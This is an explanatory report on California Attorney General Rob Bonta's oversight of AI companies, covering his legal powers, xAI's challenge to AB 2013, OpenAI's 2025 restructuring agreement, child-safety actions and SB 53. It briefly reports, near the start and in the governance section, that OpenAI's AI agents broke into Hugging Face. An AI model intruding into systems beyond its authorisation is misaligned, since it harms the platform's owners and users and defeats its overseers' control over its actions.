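# California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the oversight of OpenAI and other AI companies

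## The Attorney General's powers over AI companies, and their limits

The Attorney General of California is the state's elected chief law officer and heads its Department of Justice. Rob Bonta, a Democrat, has held the post since April 2021. California has no agency that licenses AI models, so the Attorney General and the department (together, "the office") do much of the policing of AI companies. The office mostly uses powers that long predate AI.

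Several of those powers apply to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. That month the Attorney General's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that set the conditions under which it would not oppose the change. In November 2026 the office sued the company after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

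Born in the Philippines and raised in California, Bonta spent nine years as a deputy city attorney in San Francisco and then eight in the State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him attorney general to succeed Xavier Becerra, who had left to become US Secretary of Health and Human Services. Bonta won a full term in 2022 with 59% of the vote and another on November 3, 2026. The Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026) reported an early count of 63.6% for Bonta and 36.4% for the Republican Michael Gates. Those figures may change, since the state has until December 11 to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026). Becerra won the governor's race the same day, as Kuang (2026) reported in *California picks Xavier Becerra to replace Gavin Newsom as governor*.

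### Why California law reaches a Delaware company

OpenAI's nonprofit and its business are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law governs their internal affairs, such as the duties of directors. California's charity statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act), applies based on who holds charitable property. The text in Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009) covers charitable corporations, trustees and "other legal entities holding property for charitable purposes" over which the state has supervisory powers. The Act's definition of a charitable corporation includes out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. OpenAI does both from its San Francisco headquarters. The California Attorney General's office interprets its authority broadly. Its presentation *Attorney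 General's Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers* lists anyone who accepts property for a charitable purpose among those it oversees.

The office's other powers do not depend on the place of incorporation either. Consumer and nuisance law apply to conduct and harm in California, and the state's AI statutes mostly apply to companies that offer their systems to Californians. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to another state, it might gain an argument against charity supervision, but it would gain very little protection from these other laws as long as Californians used ChatGPT.

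### Four powers

| Power | What triggers it | What the Attorney General must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of charities | An organization holds assets for a charitable purpose | Misuse of the assets, or a breach of charity law or of the organization's own articles | Return of assets, removal of directors, a halt to a transaction, payment of the office's costs |
| Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | A business practice | That the practice is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | An injunction, restitution, penalties of up to $2,500 per violation |
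| Public nuisance | Harm to a right that a community shares, such as health or safety | A substantial and unreasonable interference that the defendant caused or helped to cause | Abatement: ending the harm, or paying to clean it up |
| Statutes written for AI | Conduct that the statute defines, such as releasing a model | Failure to carry out the specific duty | The statute's own penalties or, where it has none, usually those of the UCL |

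**Supervision of charities** falls to the Attorney General because a charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, so there is usually nobody else with both the standing and the will to sue when its directors act improperly. The California Supreme Court gave roughly that reason in 1964 for treating the Attorney General as the public's representative. The current statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 12598*, gives the Attorney General "primary responsibility" for protecting charitable assets. The office can recover its lawyers' and experts' fees from the charity and from individual defendants, while a charity can recover its own costs only if a court finds the suit frivolous or in bad faith. The office can also suspend a charity's registration on its own finding of a violation, subject to the charity's right to a hearing.

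The **UCL** is the broadest of the four. It bans "unlawful" business practices, so breaking almost any other statute in the course of business can also violate the UCL. It also bans "unfair" practices, which can include conduct that no statute forbids, though California courts have never settled on one test for unfairness. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property, but the Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone did. The penalty for each violation is small, but a court can count violations by the customer, so the total could be large for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. Section 12598 lists the UCL among the laws that the office can use against charities, so the same facts can support both a UCL claim and a charity-law claim.

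**Public nuisance** law developed to deal with problems such as blocked roads and polluted water, and its use against products is contested. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay into a fund to remove lead paint from older homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance verdict against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that the doctrine does not cover the sale of lawful products. An AI company facing a nuisance claim in California will want the court to adopt the Oklahoma court's reasoning, but no one can be confident how such a claim would fare until a court rules on one.

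**Statutes written for AI** are narrower, and violations are easier to prove because the Attorney General's office only has to show that a developer did not do what the statute requires. It does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The best known of these statutes is SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

### From advisory to lawsuit

The office's mildest option is to publish its reading of the law. On January 13, 2025, it issued two legal advisories on AI, one for businesses in general and one for healthcare, neither of which created a duty. The general advisory covered existing consumer, civil-rights, competition and privacy law, with examples of how a company may break it, such as overstating what its AI system can do or claiming without basis that the system is free of bias. In the same advisory, the office warned suppliers that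 they may be liable if they know, or should know, that customers will use their AI to break the law. This warning is the advisory's most consequential point for developers of general-purpose models. The healthcare advisory, according to AGORA's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* (2025), covers the use of AI to override doctors' decisions, to discriminate, or to infringe patients' privacy.

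Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025) quotes Bonta as saying that California "is not the wild west". In a note to clients, *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery read the advisories as showing a willingness "to push the limits of applying existing law to AI". That seems right, since an advisory is an argument that no court has yet tested.

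A warning letter to a named company has no legal force, and the company can ignore it. But the company will have difficulty claiming later that it didn't know about the problem, and a judge may be less lenient about harm that continued after the letter arrived.

The Attorney General's office can use an investigative subpoena to require a company to provide documents or answers before the office files any suit. If the company refuses, a court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. A subpoena cannot make a company change its product.

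A negotiated agreement can do that without the office having to prove anything, because the company consents. If a judge enters the terms as a court judgment, a breach can be contempt, but if the agreement is only a signed document, the office must normally go to court to enforce it.

The office can impose an order on an unwilling company only by suing. Lawsuits are slow, and a judge may reject the office's legal theory. A loss on public nuisance, for example, would weaken every later letter that relied on that theory.

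Overseeing AI companies requires staff who understand the technology. The American Bazaar reported in March 2026 that Bonta was building an AI accountability program in his office.

### The Constitution as a limit: xAI's suit over AB 2013

The fullest test so far of the office's power over AI developers is a lawsuit against Bonta over AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system that Californians can use. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic (machine-generated) data.

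The statute has no penalty clause. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected it to be enforced through the UCL and noted that the office had issued no guidance on how much detail is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries anyway. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Bonta in federal court on December 29, 2025, and posted a short disclosure the next day.

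xAI's first argument concerns property. The Fifth Amendment bars government from taking private property without compensation, and the US Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can count as property. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that a model is only as good as its data, that developers compete to find sources their rivals lack, and that AB 2013 would hand those rivals "a roadmap". Consumers would gain little, on this account, because they care how a model performs and not what went into it. The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI here, as Sokhansanj observed, since a company that built a model before the law existed could reasonably have expected to keep its secrets.

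xAI's second argument was that California was compelling it to talk about how it builds Grok. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. xAI also argued, third, that the statute is too vague to follow.

California answered that the law requires companies to disclose only factual and commercial information, not trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

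On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue, finding the threat of enforcement credible because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal found xAI's trade secrets case too abstract. The company had described how datasets might be valuable secrets without alleging that its own were unique, unusually large, or cleaned in a distinctive way.

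The speech claim came closer to succeeding, and it depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A third, more lenient test applies to some requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes parts of the order in which the judge is dismissive of the idea that no consumer could use the information. In the quoted parts, Bernal also concedes "a distinct possibility" that xAI, though denied a preliminary injunction, will win on this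 claim once there is more evidence.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on November 18, 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and Bernal has paused the case in the lower court in the meantime. So the March order is still the latest ruling, and the duty to publish remains in force.

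Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the appeal could affect more than training data: a broad ruling for the company, now renamed SpaceXAI, could undermine the disclosure duties in SB 53 and in similar laws in New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis to sue, so the state and its supporters want the lenient one. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the argument for the lenient test, which is that accurate information about a product helps the public choose, and xAI has not shown that providing it is a heavy burden. SB 53 is safer than AB 2013 from the property claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but it has no similar protection against the speech claim.

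The state's best answer to xAI's trade-secret claim is that AB 2013 requires very little disclosure. OpenAI's summary, for example, sorts its data into broad groups such as public material, partners' data, and information from users. If the Attorney General's office accepts summaries like that, the law will probably survive, but the public will learn little from it. If the office demands more detail, it strengthens xAI's claim that complying means giving up trade secrets, though xAI would still have to identify those secrets specifically.

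### Federal pre-emption

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as pre-emption. xAI's motion makes no use of it.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to restrict them through the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot invalidate a state statute by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general override.

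Supporters of a federal override argue that AI models are national products. They say fifty sets of rules would cost money to follow, burden small companies most, and let the strictest large state set policy for everyone else. Defenders of state law reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace it, so removing state rules now would mostly leave no rules. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". The cost argument has some force against detailed and conflicting mandates, but less against a duty like AB 2013's, which OpenAI met with a web page that anyone in the country can read.

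A federal override would also affect the office's four powers unequally. Its most obvious target would be statutes written for AI. Charity law, the UCL and public nuisance apply to every kind of business, and drafts of the 2025 moratorium made exceptions for many such general laws. A future Congress could pass a broader override, but it would have to displace state charity law as well to remove OpenAI entirely from the office's reach.

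## The review of OpenAI's restructuring

A charity may own a business, bring investors into it, or sell it, but it must receive at least fair value for any charitable property that passes to private owners, and what it receives is also charitable property. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to the charitable purpose of funding AI research and technology that would benefit the public.

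When a charity works through a company with private investors, courts have looked beyond price and asked whether the charity keeps enough control to hold the company to the charitable purpose. They developed this rule in federal tax cases about nonprofit hospitals and surgery centers. A charity that gives up control may still comply if it gets full value and the money goes to the same purpose. The usual California precedent is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

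The petitioning coalition and OpenAI disagreed about what the charitable property was. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said it was everything the nonprofit had built, including its technology. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said it was mainly the nonprofit's equity in its for-profit arm. If the property is equity, exchanging it for shares of equal value diverts nothing from the charity. But if it includes control over how a powerful technology develops, a fair price is hard to set, because the nonprofit could not buy that control anywhere else.

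### From the first plan to the deal

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and investors' returns were capped, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. Even the petitioners called this structure "technically acceptable". They thought it had failed in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back after most of the staff threatened to quit. OpenAI's lawyers disagreed because the nonprofit afterward added independent directors and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules.

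In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. Bonta's office sent OpenAI questions on December 6, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. The office asked how the company would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. OpenAI published its plan later that month. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

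Both competitors and charities opposed the plan. Meta urged Bonta to block it, arguing that startups would copy it to enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they made money. On April 9, 2025, more than 50 California organizations petitioned Bonta to sue, to halt the restructuring, and to have OpenAI's charitable assets valued and moved to an independent nonprofit, much as Blue Cross had funded new foundations. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* said up to $300 billion was at stake.

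Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, was already suing to stop the plan and wanted the Attorney General to join him. The office declined in a letter that became public on April 15. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest. OpenAI's lawyers described the letter as a denial of "relator status", which lets a private party sue in the Attorney General's name. The office continued its own review, and its refusal to join Musk did not mean it accepted OpenAI's plan.

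On May 5 OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI also listed talks with both offices among its reasons, so the reviews almost certainly influenced the decision.

In that letter, OpenAI's fullest defense, its lawyers argued that the petitioners were attacking a "conversion" that nobody was proposing any longer, since the nonprofit would keep control of the business. They said the precedents from the 1990s didn't apply because those cases rested on a statute about health facilities. They also said OpenAI wanted to change its unusual structure because it had led many investors to decline, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on the change.

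The lawyers declined to argue whether California has authority over a Delaware nonprofit, saying the question was not worth addressing while the two sides were cooperating. No court has decided the question in OpenAI's case. But the agreement OpenAI signed in October names OpenAI as an example of the out-of-state nonprofits that the Supervision Act covers, which would make the point harder to contest later.

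### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta announced the result on October 28, 2025, saying that his office had won concessions on charitable assets, on safety, and on keeping OpenAI in California (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In a memorandum of understanding (MOU) dated a day earlier, the office promised not to object to the recapitalization, which turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC (California Attorney General, 2025).

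The office promised not to object to the deal, which is weaker than finding it lawful. It relied on information from OpenAI, including OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. The promise holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, and the office reserved all its rights.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through a special class of stock, Class N. As long as it holds those shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It must also approve certain decisions in advance, such as a sale of the company or a change to the PBC's stated mission. These powers do not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake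 and still choose the PBC's board. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware PBC must balance its public mission against the interests of stockholders and of the people its conduct affects. Under the MOU, the directors of OpenAI's PBC may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would reduce revenue would therefore breach the PBC's charter. On pricing, lobbying or the choice of suppliers, directors may weigh profit as they would at any other PBC.

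The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) applies this rule to particular models. When OpenAI created it (OpenAI, 2024), the committee only made recommendations, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. Under the MOU, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and the PBC effectively needs its approval for actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, who was the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter when the deal closed, must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the PBC's. The chair may still attend all the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

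Senior PBC staff must also be available to meet with the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year, with an agenda agreed in advance. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In another clause, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers, a concern Bonta had raised in a letter that September, but the clause sets no standard for judging whether OpenAI has done so.

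The Foundation must give the office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Suppose the PBC's directors want to move its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin. OpenAI agreed in the MOU to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. The Foundation would have to notify the Attorney General's office 21 days before consenting to the move, and the 21 days would not start if the notice omitted material facts. The office could demand more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but it could not refuse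 permission. To stop the move, it would have to persuade a judge, ideally within the 21 days, that OpenAI was breaking its promise or that the directors were breaching their duties. OpenAI would reply that the exception for Delaware duties covers its decision. If the judge did not intervene, the Foundation could consent on day 22.

If OpenAI left California, the office could still take it to San Francisco Superior Court for breaching the MOU. Both sides agreed that this court would hear disputes under the MOU, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing.

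### Delaware's parallel review

Jennings had at least as strong a claim to review the deal as Bonta did, because she is the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. Her office regards the Attorney General as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She issued a Statement of No Objection on the same day as Bonta's announcement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says she hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction.

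The two offices coordinated, and their terms largely match. Jennings's list includes the power over directors, the mission-only rule for safety, and the SSC's authority to halt a release. It omits the pledge to keep the headquarters in California, a local interest of Bonta's that has little to do with whether OpenAI honors its charitable purpose. Both offices can enforce the shared terms. If a future Attorney General of California lost interest in OpenAI, Delaware's could still act, since Delaware's authority over a Delaware corporation is not in doubt.

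### Objections to the deal

The most detailed outside assessment came from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at two AI safety groups. It had opposed the restructuring from the start. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaigners called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Their comparison shows how much depends on the baseline:

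| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors; approves safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | About 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

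OpenAI conceded a great deal compared with its 2024 plan, but the nonprofit still lost the day-to-day control and the claim to profits above the cap that it had under the old structure. Bonta and Jennings could have sued to preserve that structure, but they would have had to win on contested legal questions, and OpenAI would have argued that it couldn't raise enough money without the change.

Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, rejected the deal, saying that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

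#### Overlapping boards

Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so in using the Foundation's power to remove PBC directors, they would mostly be deciding whether to remove themselves. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a more independent safety committee. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role" but that the committee's value would depend on who served on it.

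The MOU partly addresses this by requiring annual training for directors who serve on both boards, an independent majority on the PBC's board, and, within a year, a second Foundation director (in addition to the SSC's chair) with no seat on the PBC's board. But the PBC's board decides which of its directors count as independent. OpenAI's letter to Bonta listed Adam D'Angelo and Bret Taylor among the independent directors. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics issued on the deal's first anniversary, D'Angelo held personal equity in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the MOU. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These interests don't prove that either director acted improperly, but they do suggest that the strictness of the independence rule depends on the PBC's board.

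OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. Christiano is a leading AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the SSC and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In its announcement, the Foundation credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance. Christiano also advises a US government body that evaluates AI models, and in that job he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

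Christiano's arrival is the clearest change in the SSC since the deal. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The Report Card described the appointment as the bare minimum, made during an uproar over OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. It is right that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the PBC's board, and the two bankers whom OpenAI added in July 2026 joined both boards. But the MOU asked for two such directors, so OpenAI has complied.

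The MOU doesn't require the Foundation to staff and fund the SSC properly, although the same critics claim it does. Not For Private Gain had proposed full-time staff and outside experts because part-time directors can't check the work of thousands of employees. The lack of such a requirement seems more serious than the overlap between the boards, because the committee can use its legal power to halt a release only if it learns of a problem in time.

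#### The 26% stake

The petitioners considered 26% too little for an organization that had once owned everything. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen had urged both attorneys general to reject an earlier figure of $100 billion. OpenAI maintained that the nonprofit was exchanging one set of financial interests for another and would become one of the best-resourced charities in history. Jennings also had Moelis's analysis. Outsiders can't readily check the exchange because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the old profit caps or the terms of the warrant, which gives the Foundation a right to additional shares.

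The warrant pays out only if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the threshold is around $5 trillion, depending on how many new shares OpenAI issues. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would better serve the public. The mission-only rule forbids directors from acting on that incentive in safety decisions, but a violation would be very hard to prove.

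The stake's value has grown since. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times account quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, since the recapitalization came only two months before the end of the year and the wealth is in shares of a private company. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, but gave no timetable when it announced the sum.

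Aguilar and Bracy still put the Foundation's stake at 26% in July 2026. The MOU sets no minimum stake, and OpenAI has since filed confidentially for an IPO. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at the time at $852 billion. New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake but would not affect its right to appoint directors. They could still weaken its control, because the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every common share carries one vote, the other shareholders now need about 90% of their shares voted in favor to reach two-thirds of the total. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%.

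#### Enforcement

The MOU sets no fines for a breach and gives the office no power to block a transaction by itself. A company about to raise billions could decide to risk a lawsuit over a late report. In response to this concern, Attorney General Bonta said that his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Attorney General Jennings said that hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

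Bonta's office is in a better legal position than the lack of fines suggests. Before the deal, it would have had to show that directors had breached broad duties to the charity. Now it can also point to specific promises, such as appointing a director by a fixed date, and a judge can easily tell whether OpenAI kept them. Promises that call for judgment are harder to enforce. If the SSC approved a model that later did harm, the office would need to know what the committee had considered at the time. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions in writing, but the MOU does not require this.

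The office continued to investigate OpenAI after it signed. Aguilar and Bracy reported in July 2026 that the office, responding to a public records request, had confirmed to their coalition that an investigation was ongoing.

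## Child-safety warnings and the enforcement of SB 53

While his office was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, Bonta was pressing the company about children who use ChatGPT. California had no statute on chatbot safety in the summer of 2025, so he relied on general consumer law and on letters. Since January 2026 the office has also been able to enforce SB 53, which imposes duties specifically on AI developers. So far the letters have been much more visible than any enforcement of the statute.

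### The letters of 2025

On August 25, 2025, Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general that wrote to the main AI companies about children's safety. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) lists 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and makers of companion apps such as Replika. The coalition was reacting to internal Meta documents that it said allowed chatbots to engage in sexualized roleplay with children as young as eight.

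In a passage quoted by Quartz, the attorneys general argued that companies profiting from children's use of chatbots "have a legal obligation to them as consumers". They added, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They did not ask for particular product changes.

Bonta wrote to OpenAI again eleven days later, this time with Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April, and in late August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The two attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and on September 5 told the company's board that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. They wanted information about OpenAI's safety precautions and governance, and expected it to fix problems immediately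 where it could. *States warn OpenAI of 'serious concerns' with chatbot* (2025) quotes their letter as calling safety "a non-negotiable priority".

They had more leverage over OpenAI than over the other companies that received the August letter, because OpenAI needed both offices not to object to its recapitalization. *Too Much Chatter?*, by the lawyers Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), notes that they reminded the board that the plan "is subject to review". Bonta openly acknowledged this leverage, observing that the company had an incentive beyond user safety to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). By then he had discussed the Raine lawsuit with Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders, and he told Bloomberg on September 23 that he was "encouraged" by the conversation and by what the company had done since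 the suit.

OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that month. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, restrict features and hours, and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The company also developed software to estimate users' ages so it could apply stricter rules to teenagers. OpenAI had announced the parental controls three days before the September letter, so the letter did not prompt them. The Raine family's lawsuit is a more likely cause. The attorneys general probably had more influence on the clause about teenagers in October's MOU.

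### AB 1064 and the chatbot laws

Bonta also supported AB 1064, a bill to bar companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Tech groups preferred a narrower bill, SB 243, according to LexisNexis (2025).

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, which he said might end up keeping minors from using chatbots at all. The industry group American Innovators Network agreed with him in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, which called the bill's language "broad and ambiguous". The objection has some merit, because no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot will never give a harmful reply, and the words "foreseeably capable" come close to demanding that guarantee. But without AB 1064, if a chatbot harms a child in a way that no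 specific statute covers, the attorney general's office has to persuade a judge that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive under the UCL.

SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, a definition that could include ChatGPT. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Injured users can sue, and the Attorney General can enforce the same duties through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

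Operators can avoid some of these duties by not knowing a user's age. AB 1043, due to take effect in January 2027, should make that harder by requiring operating systems and app stores to give apps each user's age bracket. The law will then treat an app's developer as knowing that bracket. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties, which are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

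### The Grok investigation

Bonta's next warning came faster and cited specific laws. In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. Within weeks, people had reportedly used them to make thousands of sexualized images of women and children without their consent. Bonta announced an investigation on January 14, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Late that day, xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users (Reuters, *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*, 2026).

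Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. His office said that creating and distributing child sexual abuse material was a crime and that xAI's practices also violated civil law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The company had five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. CalMatters (2026) reported that the letter cited public-decency laws and a two-week-old statute on deepfake pornography. Bonta acknowledged that xAI had taken some steps.

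It is hard to say how much Bonta contributed to those steps, because authorities around the world were acting against the company at the same time. The outcome of his investigation is unclear.

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over the sexualized images, each under its own consumer protection statute (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. The AI business, now called SpaceXSI, replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that people who make such images should be prosecuted. Bonta's office could bring a similar suit under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

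### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 addresses catastrophes, not everyday harm to users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

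A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and follow it
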